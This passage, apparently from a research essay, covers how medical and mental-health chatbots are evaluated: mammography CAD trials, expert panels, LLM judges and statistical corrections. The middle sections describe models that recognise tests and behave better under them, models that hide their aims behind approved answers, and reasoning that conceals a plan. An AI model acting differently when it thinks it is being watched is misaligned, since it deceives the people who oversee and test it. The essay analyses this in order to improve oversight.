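The extra false alarms were foreseeable. In the test with 19 radiologists, CAD led to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false recalls for each additional cancer. But a quarter of the cases in that test had cancer. In Fenton's data, only about 5.5 in 1,000 mammograms came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. At that rate, the same changes in the radiologists' behaviour would produce about 130 false recalls for each additional cancer. Fenton's team estimated just over 150 from practice. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the test used unusually difficult cancers. Still, the test had shown the increase in false recalls, but its high proportion of cancers made that increase look small.

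It is harder to explain why CAD did not improve sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues point to the number of false marks. Even if CAD found one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to benefit. Radiologists who dismiss that many will probably dismiss some correct ones too. They may also look less carefully where the software has marked nothing, as they did in the later AI experiments on automation bias.

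Some evidence from practice supports this. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the unaided readings were relatively few and may have come from different kinds of clinic.

Fenton's and Lehman's studies were also observational, and clinics that bought CAD may have differed from those that did not. A randomised trial by Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, gave a more favourable result. It assigned 31,057 women in England to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with CAD, or both ways. One reader with CAD found virtually as many cancers as two readers. Two readers normally find more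 cancers than one, so CAD probably helped in that setting. Whether a tool works can depend on what it replaces and who uses it, so a result from one way of working may not carry over to another.

### The laboratory effect

Radiologists may behave differently in a study than in the clinic, even when no software is involved. For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), David Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic. They had also differed less from one another there, so a laboratory study may exaggerate how much experts vary.

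Other researchers found a difference in the opposite direction. In a preliminary analysis by Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), average sensitivity was 38% higher in the laboratory than in the clinic, and specificity was similar. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study also missed fewer cancers when they read the planted mammograms in one session. A developer therefore can't correct for the laboratory effect by subtracting a few points.

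The information available to the readers may explain part of the conflict. In another 2013 paper, *Screening Mammography*, Soh's team concluded that test sets describe a group's clinical performance reasonably well if the readers also get the women's earlier mammograms. Predicting how an individual radiologist will perform is harder. Correlations between test and clinical performance have mostly been modest, around 0.3 to 0.6, and sometimes absent.

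Decisions in a test also have different consequences from those in real use. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers with no limit on recalls recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases, compared with about 10% normally at a first screening in Australia. They knew no patient would be called back. They may also have expected many cancers, and they had no clinical histories or earlier images.

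### How the share of positive cases changes readers

According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America have breast cancer, while standard laboratory search tasks contain a target half the time. Some change in behaviour between the two is rational. In the standard theory of signal detection, a reader should recall a woman when

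P(image | cancer) / P(image | no cancer) > (cost of a false recall / cost of a missed cancer) × (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of women with cancer. The last factor is 1 if half the women have cancer and 249 if 4 in 1,000 do. A radiologist who follows this rule needs far stronger evidence in the clinic, and so misses more of the faint cancers.

Expectations also affect how long people look. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays. The researchers told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal films, although the true number was always 15. The radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on each normal film when they expected few abnormal ones, and 17–18 seconds when they expected many.

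People may not adjust on their own when the real share of positive cases changes. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices who looked for abnormal blood cells changed their threshold only when they got feedback on their answers. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake positives to make people more alert helped participants in a simulated screening task find more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms nearly tripled.

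Clinicians who expect difficult conversations will probably be more alert than moderators who check ordinary traffic, so the share of bad answers the clinicians catch in a study is a poor guide to how well human review will work after release. The clinicians may also object to too many answers that are acceptable.

### What the MASAI trial added

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided most of these problems by testing AI in a working screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on the AI's risk score, and the software marked suspicious findings for them.

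The researchers then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
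| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI screening narrowly passed the non-inferiority test. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that it was too small to do so. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers.

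The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found, but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the next two years. Some of the remaining cancers might have appeared later, in which case finding them early could be a benefit. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these possibilities in a way that no reader study could.

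MASAI tested one way of using AI in one country, so other screening programmes still have reason to run their own trials. England has begun recruiting for EDITH, a study that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Single answers and long conversations

Most clinician evaluations of chatbots are still at the reader-study stage, and the clinicians often judge less material than a radiologist would. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues rated single answers, although the effects of mental health support can take months to appear. Jafari and colleagues note that clinical guidelines assume a continuing relationship with a patient and do not translate directly into ratings of a single turn of dialogue.

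A low failure rate per answer can become a high rate per conversation. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 answers has about a 40% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Real failures are probably not independent, because a chatbot that has accepted a user's delusion in one answer may build on it in later ones. That would concentrate the failures in fewer conversations and make those conversations worse. A panel that sees only first answers can't detect this pattern.

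Experts can judge whole conversations instead, but this takes longer. If an answer takes three minutes to judge and a long conversation takes thirty, the same panel can judge only a tenth as many cases in the same time. If it finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then ten times as high. The smaller sample is usually worth accepting when the safety claim is about conversations. The conversations also can't follow fixed scripts, because a real user reacts to what the chatbot has just written.

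### Written prompts and real users

Jafari and colleagues' prompts cover the risks evenly, but real conversations do not. Someone in distress may deny it or mention it only in passing while asking about something else. The same answer may help one user and harm another because of facts the experts can't see.

A set of prompts about crises also hides the harm from false alarms, much as the CAD test sets did. Suppose that after an update, a chatbot responds well to 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, up from 80%, but treats 3% of all other users as if they were in crisis, up from 1%. On OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show such signs, the update would help 70 more people in every million and wrongly treat nearly 20,000 more as in crisis. A panel that rated only crisis prompts would report the improvement and miss the false alarms. These can do harm because, as Jafari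 and colleagues point out, a generic disclaimer or a refusal can feel invalidating.

The closest equivalent to MASAI would be to assign users at random to the old or new version and follow what happens to them. That would require consent, strong privacy protection, a way to learn about outcomes outside the chat, and a very large number of users. The final analysis of MASAI was based on 175 interval cancers among about 106,000 women. If the outcome were a psychiatric emergency that affected 1 user in 10,000, researchers would need 1.75 million users to observe as many events. Large developers have that many users, but outside researchers generally can't assign them to versions.

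A cheaper step is to replace the invented prompts with a random sample of real conversations from users who agree to share them, and have experts rate those conversations. But these users may differ from those who refuse, especially when the subject is suicide.

### The version tested and the version in use

Jafari and colleagues accessed four named models through the developers' programming interfaces, with default settings. A person who uses a chatbot app may get the same model with different instructions, a memory of earlier chats or a filter that redirects some messages. A panel's result applies to the model as configured for the test, so a study should record the whole configuration.

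Slow studies in medicine have the same difficulty. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026. Critics of Fenton's study could object that the manufacturer had updated its software since 2002, but Lehman's later study showed that digital mammograms and newer readings had not changed the conclusion. Delay is a bigger problem for chatbots because developers update them so often.

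Repeating a full study after every update is unrealistic. A developer can instead run a *bridging study*, in which experts rate the old and new versions on the same cases and the developer tests for non-inferiority, meaning that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. The developer should compare each later update with the version that the original panel rated. Otherwise, ten updates that each lose one percentage point could all pass a two-point margin, for a total loss of ten points.

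### When models recognise a test

Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that some advanced language models can distinguish test conversations from real use much better than chance. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. In several experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested. The size of the effect varies with the model and the test, and recognising a test doesn't always change a model's answer.

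Prompts written for a panel may be easy to recognise, because they often state symptoms clearly, stick to one topic and come without any history. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer in 1% of conversations that it takes for tests and in 5% of the others. It recognises 80% of the panel's prompts and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. The panel will observe a failure rate of

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.8%

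but the rate in real use will be

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%.

More experts and more prompts of the same kind would only make the 1.8% more precise.

Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by replaying real conversations up to the point where the model must answer. They can also give the model matched prompts that differ mainly in how artificial they look. If it behaves worse on the realistic ones, the panel's result is probably too favourable, but if it behaves equally well on both, it may have recognised both as tests.

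### From outputs to dispositions

Even a panel result that carries over to most real conversations doesn't show why the model behaves well. One model might try to help users in the way its developers intend, while another has different aims and gives approved answers whenever it thinks someone may be checking. If the experts see the same answers from both, they should give both the same ratings.

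Bayes' rule shows how much the ratings can reveal:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(ratings | shares the aims) / P(ratings | only appears to)

If both models would certainly pass every case, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, whether the panel rates 300 answers or 300,000. Ratings help only to the extent that the second model sometimes fails a case.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model only appears to share the developer's aims. Suppose also that a model which truly shares them would always pass. If a pretending model failed to recognise 5% of tests and gave a bad answer in half of those, 300 clean ratings would reduce the 10% to less than 0.01%. But if it failed to recognise only one test in 1,000 and gave a bad answer in one in 100 of those, the probability would still be about 10%. Clean ratings from a panel are therefore strong evidence against pretence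 only if a pretending model would slip often enough to be caught. Good answers to distressed users may also be weak evidence of how a model would act elsewhere, because a model with a hidden aim may have no reason to treat those users badly.

Other evidence could separate the two models. Monitoring real use can reveal behaviour that appears only outside tests. However, it can miss harm that looks like ordinary work, and a model may suspect it is being monitored. Testers can also build situations in which misbehaviour would seem to benefit the model and go unobserved, but the result depends on whether the model believed the situation was real.

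Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can reveal a plan that the final answer conceals. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to stop writing it down but continue the behaviour.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In some experiments, misbehaviour increased when they suppressed signals associated with recognising a test. A panel that sees only the model's answers cannot obtain this evidence. However, suppressing a signal can disturb other parts of the model, and finding no suspicious signal may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong one.

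The auditing games give only a rough idea of how well such methods work together, because the researchers planted the hidden objectives themselves and could check the auditors' answers. Nobody can check answers this way for an objective that a model might acquire by accident in ordinary training.

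## What automated evaluations add and where they err

An automated evaluation uses an LLM judge, so it can cover the 300,000 conversations that would take experts 30,000 hours to rate, at a small fraction of the cost. The result then depends on the judge's mistakes, and the judge may make the same mistake thousands of times.

### From prompt to score

An automated evaluation starts with a set of prompts. Developers take them from real conversations, write them by hand or have a language model play the user, as Transluce did. The model being tested answers each prompt, often several times because its answers vary. Software then sends each answer to an LLM judge with a rubric and averages the judge's verdicts, usually by topic and by model version.

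An LLM judge can be given almost the same instructions as a human rater. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians and nine LLM judges assessed short answers to German medical questions. The prompt told each judge to act as a medical expert and then repeated the physicians' guidelines. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and five models' answers, and had to label each model's answer correct, incorrect or beyond its expertise. The software accepted only those labels, so it could count them without anyone reading the output.

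Longer answers usually need a rubric with several criteria. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, combined the judge's verdicts into a percentage:

score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of criterion i, and sᵢ is how fully the judge thinks the answer meets it, from 0 to 1. Suppose a rubric for replies to suicidal users gives 5 points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, 3 for naming a crisis service and 2 for a warm tone. A warm reply that names a service but doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts scores 50%, and so does a cold reply that asks about them but offers nothing else. A clinician might think one of these replies is much worse than the other.

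A judge can detect an error only if there is evidence of it in the material the judge sees. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents that work with electronic health records, such as skipping a required blood test before ordering a drug. Six judges assessed 416 faulty records and a correct version of each. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records, and if the error had not changed the answer, they flagged the faulty and correct versions about equally often. When they could see the agent's actions and the data it had received, they flagged the faulty records with unchanged answers 81 percentage points more often than the correct versions, and the share of correct records they flagged fell to 7%.

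### What scale buys

A large automated evaluation has very little sampling error. If a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for a random sample of 300 conversations and about 0.25 points for one of 30,000. The larger sample could also cover 50 topics with 600 conversations each, for a margin of about 1.7 points per topic, while the smaller one would have six per topic.

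Automated scoring also makes it practical to test every new version of a system. Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart, on the same 823 cases. Clinicians wrote rubrics for each case in advance, at about 18 minutes and $29.50 per rubric, and an LLM used them to score every version. The median score was about 84% for the first four versions and 95% for the last three, which used newer underlying models. Without the LLM, clinicians would have had to read thousands of notes to score all seven versions.

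Adding cases does not reduce an error that affects all of them. Suppose the judge misses two in five failures and never flags a good conversation. If the true failure rate is 5%, the measured rate will be about 3%. With 30,000 conversations the margin of error is 0.2 points, so the confidence interval will exclude the true rate. A larger sample also won't correct for a rubric that leaves out an important danger, or for prompts that don't resemble what real users write.

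### Comparisons with clinicians

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, had a jury of three language models score 3,334 diagnoses for 300 South African hospital cases. Pairs of specialists had made their own diagnosis for each case and scored 330 of the same diagnoses. The jury scored about a point lower than the specialists on a five-point scale but ranked the diagnoses in a broadly similar order. On patient safety, its rank correlation with the specialists was 0.52. A second group of specialists rescored 30 diagnoses, and their correlation with the first group was 0.29, though with so few diagnoses the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

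The study's most striking result is that the jury rated 4.2% of the diagnoses that the first specialists considered risky at least three points safer than those specialists did, compared with 16.7% for the second group. But judging from the percentages, that was about 4 of 95 diagnoses for the jury and 2 of 12 for the second group. The jury also received the first specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the right answer, and comparing a diagnosis with an expert's is easier than judging it without one. A judge assessing replies to a person in distress would have no verified right answer to compare them with.

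For each case, Shah and colleagues had two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 model each write a rubric, then measured how similarly the rubrics ranked ten notes. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Hyperscribe versions | Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics | Agreement between a clinician's and the LLM's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
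| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

The LLM's rubrics caught up mainly because the clinicians' rubrics came to agree less with each other. Average agreement between clinicians fell by about 0.12, while their agreement with the LLM rose by about 0.06. Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to better notes, since ten good notes are hard to rank.

No clinician scored the notes in this comparison. The same LLM applied all three rubrics, so any bias in its scoring could have made the rankings more alike. Its scores also affected which of the clinicians' rubrics were used. A rubric passed only if the LLM, using it, always scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite, and nearly half of the clinicians' rubrics failed. The company that makes Hyperscribe funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

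In the German study, the best automated judge agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as the average physician agreed with the other nine (kappa 0.694 versus 0.709). The task suited a judge well because each answer was a short term that filled a gap in a sentence. But the judges seldom expressed uncertainty. The physicians' median rate of declining to judge rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, while the two best judges never declined, so a developer would have no indication from them of which verdicts a physician should check.

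Judges did worse on a more open-ended task. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Four models answered and then served as judges. An answer was acceptable if it acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. The table shows how many of 50 sampled answers each rater accepted.

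| Rater | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Clinician G | 70% |
| Clinician O | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |

All four judges accepted clearly more answers than Clinician O, but only GPT-5.5 accepted clearly more than Clinician G. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 answers, possibly because one wanted the chatbot to ask questions before advising and the other was content with cautious advice. Afrasyab, a physician, was the study's sole author, its third rater and the founder of the company that funded it. The comparison with the two clinicians doesn't depend on Afrasyab's ratings, but two clinicians and 50 answers are too few to show how lenient judges are in general.

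### Lenient, strict and inconsistent judges

Other studies also found lenient judges. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback on school pupils' programs but less than 25% of invalid feedback. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four judges on answers that might violate human rights. Three missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse.

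Some automated judges are far too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main judge rated 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while a majority of physicians rated only 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged all eight answers that the physicians rejected, but eight cases are too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as 63%. A strict judge can still be useful for choosing which answers experts should read, but 44% would be far too high as an estimate of how often the model is unsafe.

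A judge's strictness mostly cancels out in a comparison of two models, as an expert's does, but favouritism doesn't. Four of five judges in the German study rated their own model's answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. In Afrasyab's experiment, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. This difference moved it from second place to third. Rouillard and colleagues found no such favouritism, but a developer can easily avoid the risk by choosing a judge from another company. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a judge from the same family may also miss errors that the tested model can't recognise.

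Features of an answer that are unrelated to its quality can change a judge's verdict. The same review describes judges that reward fluent writing despite factual errors and mistake an assertive tone for professional credibility. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve biases of this kind and found that strong models were still susceptible to several. More capable judges tend to be more consistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, and one of the strongest changed 14.7%.

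Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, measured how much the choice of judge matters by having 880 raters score the same 189 interviews for depression. Each rater was one of 11 open models with a particular prompt and scoring method. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Two models ranked people by risk almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but at the standard cut-off one would flag 24 people in every 100 and the other 80.

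When Lin reversed the letters on the answer options, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. Some of these models were small, and a current frontier model's results would probably vary less. But if a developer reports a failure rate from one judge and one prompt, readers can't tell how much another reasonable setup would change it.

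### Why more judges add little

Averaging several judges seems an obvious remedy, but it works well only if they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of:

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance keeps falling as the developer adds judges. If ρ is 0.4, the variance can never fall below 0.4σ², however many judges there are. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well, often called the number of *effective votes*:

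k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The design effect applies to judges that share mistakes, just as it does to ratings from the same expert. The number of effective votes can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called language inference. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

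In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) expanded the panel to 32 judges and measured its value in several ways on three language-inference tasks.

| What the measure compares | Value of 32 judges |
|---|---|
| Whether each judge matches the majority label | 1.97–2.23 effective votes |
| How closely the judges' mix of labels matches the human mix | 2.30–3.75 human labels |
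| How varied the judges' departures from the human mix are | 4.24–6.50 human labels |

By the second measure in the table, which is the most relevant to a developer that wants to know how opinion divides, Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 human labels. Those labels are random draws from the crowd that labelled each item, so the figures don't mean that 32 judges are worth two to four psychiatrists. Language inference is also very different from judging a suicidal conversation, where the correlation could be higher or lower. When Li and colleagues had a different panel of 32 judges assess toxic comments, the three measures ranged from 1.5 to 2.8.

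Medical studies show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the German study, the best combination of five judges had a kappa of 0.695 with the physicians, compared with 0.694 for its best member alone. In the study by Rouillard and colleagues, at least one of the three models made a severe error about risk in eight cases, and most of the jury made the error in five of those cases. Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. All four of Afrasyab's judges accepted the same 31 answers, but Clinician O rejected eight of them and Clinician G rejected five.

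Counting correlated votes as independent can make chance differences look real. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant preference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

A different kind of check may add more than another language model. Ghafouri combined the LLM judges with a program that applied fixed rules to the full health record, and together they detected 97% of the planted errors. That figure is inflated because the rules covered patient identity, doses and required tests, among other things, and Ghafouri had planted many of the errors in those same areas. But there was little reason to expect the program to make the same mistakes as the judges. Even among language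 models, Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes slightly improved the majority's accuracy. However, they chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same items.

### Why matching clinicians' agreement is not enough

Researchers often defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with clinicians as well as clinicians agree with one another. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), judges' scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 79–93% of the time, depending on the criterion, and clinicians were within one point of each other 63–93% of the time. This is a reasonable first test, but a judge can pass it and still miss most dangerous answers.

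Suppose a clinician rates 1,000 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and notes which unacceptable ones are dangerous. A second clinician and an LLM judge then rate the same answers.

| First clinician's rating | Answers | Second clinician agrees | LLM judge agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Unacceptable, minor fault | 180 | 126 | 140 |
| Unacceptable, dangerous | 20 | 19 | 5 |
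| All answers | 1,000 | 865 | 865 |
| Kappa | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The automated judge agrees with the first clinician exactly as often as the second clinician does, and kappa is the same. But the judge misses 15 dangerous answers, while the second clinician misses one. The judge's overall agreement is just as high because it catches more minor faults. Researchers would probably not notice this difference in a typical validation sample of 100 answers, which would contain about two dangerous ones.

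Some evidence suggests that real judges diverge from experts where the stakes are higher. In PatientAgentBench, agreement was lowest on clinical safety, though the judges were stricter there, scoring almost a point below the clinicians. Afrasyab's judges were more lenient than the majority of the human raters by 29 percentage points on clinical questions where important information was missing, but by only 3 points on administrative tasks. That comparison rests on 28 clinical and 8 administrative answers, which Afrasyab sorted into the two groups. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and colleagues in which judges noticed content that had been added to clinical notes or altered, but did little better than chance at noticing omissions. In a conversation about suicide, the chatbot's most dangerous failure may well be leaving out a question it should have asked.

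The test is also easiest to pass when the experts agree least. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had an ICC of 0.087 for boundaries, and a judge could match that level of agreement with scores almost unrelated to theirs. A judge's consistency doesn't establish its accuracy either. Lin's raters gave very consistent answers across the symptoms of depression, but the more consistent raters were no more accurate than the others.

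*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that agreement studies show whether a judge ranks answers as people do, but not what it misses. Measuring that requires a test set with enough dangerous answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing judges on known errors of varying severity, because a judge that confuses minor errors with life-threatening ones can do great harm and is hard to detect. Ghafouri's paired records are one way to do this. A developer could take good replies to suicidal users, remove the question about a suicide plan or add a harmful suggestion, and check how much more often the judge rejects the altered version.

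Experts should also read the cases where they and the judge disagree, because the judge is sometimes right. In one case Rouillard and colleagues examined, the specialists had marked a diagnosis as risky because they thought it left out tuberculosis, but they had overlooked the mention of it.

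## Combining expert labels with automated grades

An LLM judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the developer knows how often it makes them. Experts can measure this on a *calibration set*, a small set of cases that both they and the judge have labelled. The developer can then use the measured error rates to correct the result of the whole automated evaluation, but the size of the calibration set limits how precise the corrected result can be.

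### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose a judge flags 6% of a chatbot's 100,000 answers as unsafe. Some flags are false alarms, and the judge also misses some unsafe answers. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe answers it leaves alone. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

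Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%, so about 3,900 answers are unsafe. The judge flags about 3,100 of them, misses the other 800 and wrongly flags about 2,900 safe answers.

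Suppose we estimate the judge's specificity from 200 answers that experts had labelled safe, of which the judge passed 194. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.946 to 0.994. That uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 6.8%, however many answers the judge grades.

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval also includes the uncertainty in the sensitivity and in the observed rate. Without their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

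[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n automated grades, θ is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the calibration set. If the sensitivity is estimated from 50 unsafe answers, the margin of error is about 3.0 percentage points. Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, and the 100,000 automated grades account for less than 1%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 2,700 safe answers instead of 200.

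The calibration set should contain mostly safe answers, even though the developer worries more about unsafe ones. Most of the chatbot's answers are safe, so a small error in the estimated specificity matters more than a larger one in the sensitivity. A formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) puts the best mix here at about ten safe answers to each unsafe one. The unsafe answers can't all be drawn from those the judge flagged, because its measured sensitivity would then be 100%.

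Leaving the judge out may be cheaper. Experts could estimate the failure rate with the same 3.0-point margin by rating 159 randomly chosen answers, whereas the judge needs 250 labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than experts who give the same number of ratings. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% even when half the answers are unsafe. By their formula, both must be about 97% when 3.9% of answers are unsafe and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but one judge was on an easier benchmark.

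Choi and colleagues had language models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of 56 pairings would have reduced the number of human labels needed on a text benchmark, and none would have on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its grading errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly.

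### Correcting with a random sample

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the experts' labels only to learn about the judge. It ignores how many unsafe answers the experts found, which is also evidence if they rated a random sample. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (expert's rating − judge's rating) in the sample

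Suppose the judge flags 6% of all answers, and experts rate a random sample of 250. In that sample, the experts find 12 unsafe answers (4.8%) and the judge flags 18 (7.2%). The estimated unsafe rate is 6% + (4.8% − 7.2%) = 3.6%. It is lower than the experts' 4.8% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged answers than the full set.

With a weak judge, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A later version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that depends on how well its verdicts correlate with the experts'. For the judge in this example, the best weight is about 0.51, which gives an estimate of 4.8% + 0.51 × (6% − 7.2%) = 4.2%.

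The *doubly robust estimator* has the same structure but allows cases to have different chances of expert review. It first predicts each expert rating from the judge's grade and averages the predictions. It then adds the experts' corrections, each divided by that case's probability of selection. The estimator is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. As Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, researchers set the probabilities themselves, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

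The table compares several ways to use 250 expert ratings when 3.9% of answers are unsafe. The margins are approximate. Every method except the one in the second row also uses the 100,000 automated grades.

| How the developer uses 250 expert ratings | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with 200 safe and 50 unsafe answers | 3.0 |
| Experts alone, random sample | 2.4 |
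| Weighted prediction-powered inference, random sample | 1.9 |
| 65 answers the judge flagged and 185 it did not | 1.4 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the rate of unsafe answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table doesn't show this advantage. Suppose the expert-rated sample came from an earlier month, when 10% of answers were unsafe and the judge would have flagged 10.7%. The unweighted prediction-powered estimate would subtract the 0.7-point difference from the 6% flagged this month and report 5.3%, although the true rate is 3.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 3.9%.

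But the judge's error rates may differ from one set of answers to another. If the calibration set contained unusually difficult safe answers, the judge might pass only 95% of them instead of 97%, and the corrected rate would then be 1.3%. For a single evaluation, a fresh random sample is usually the safer choice.

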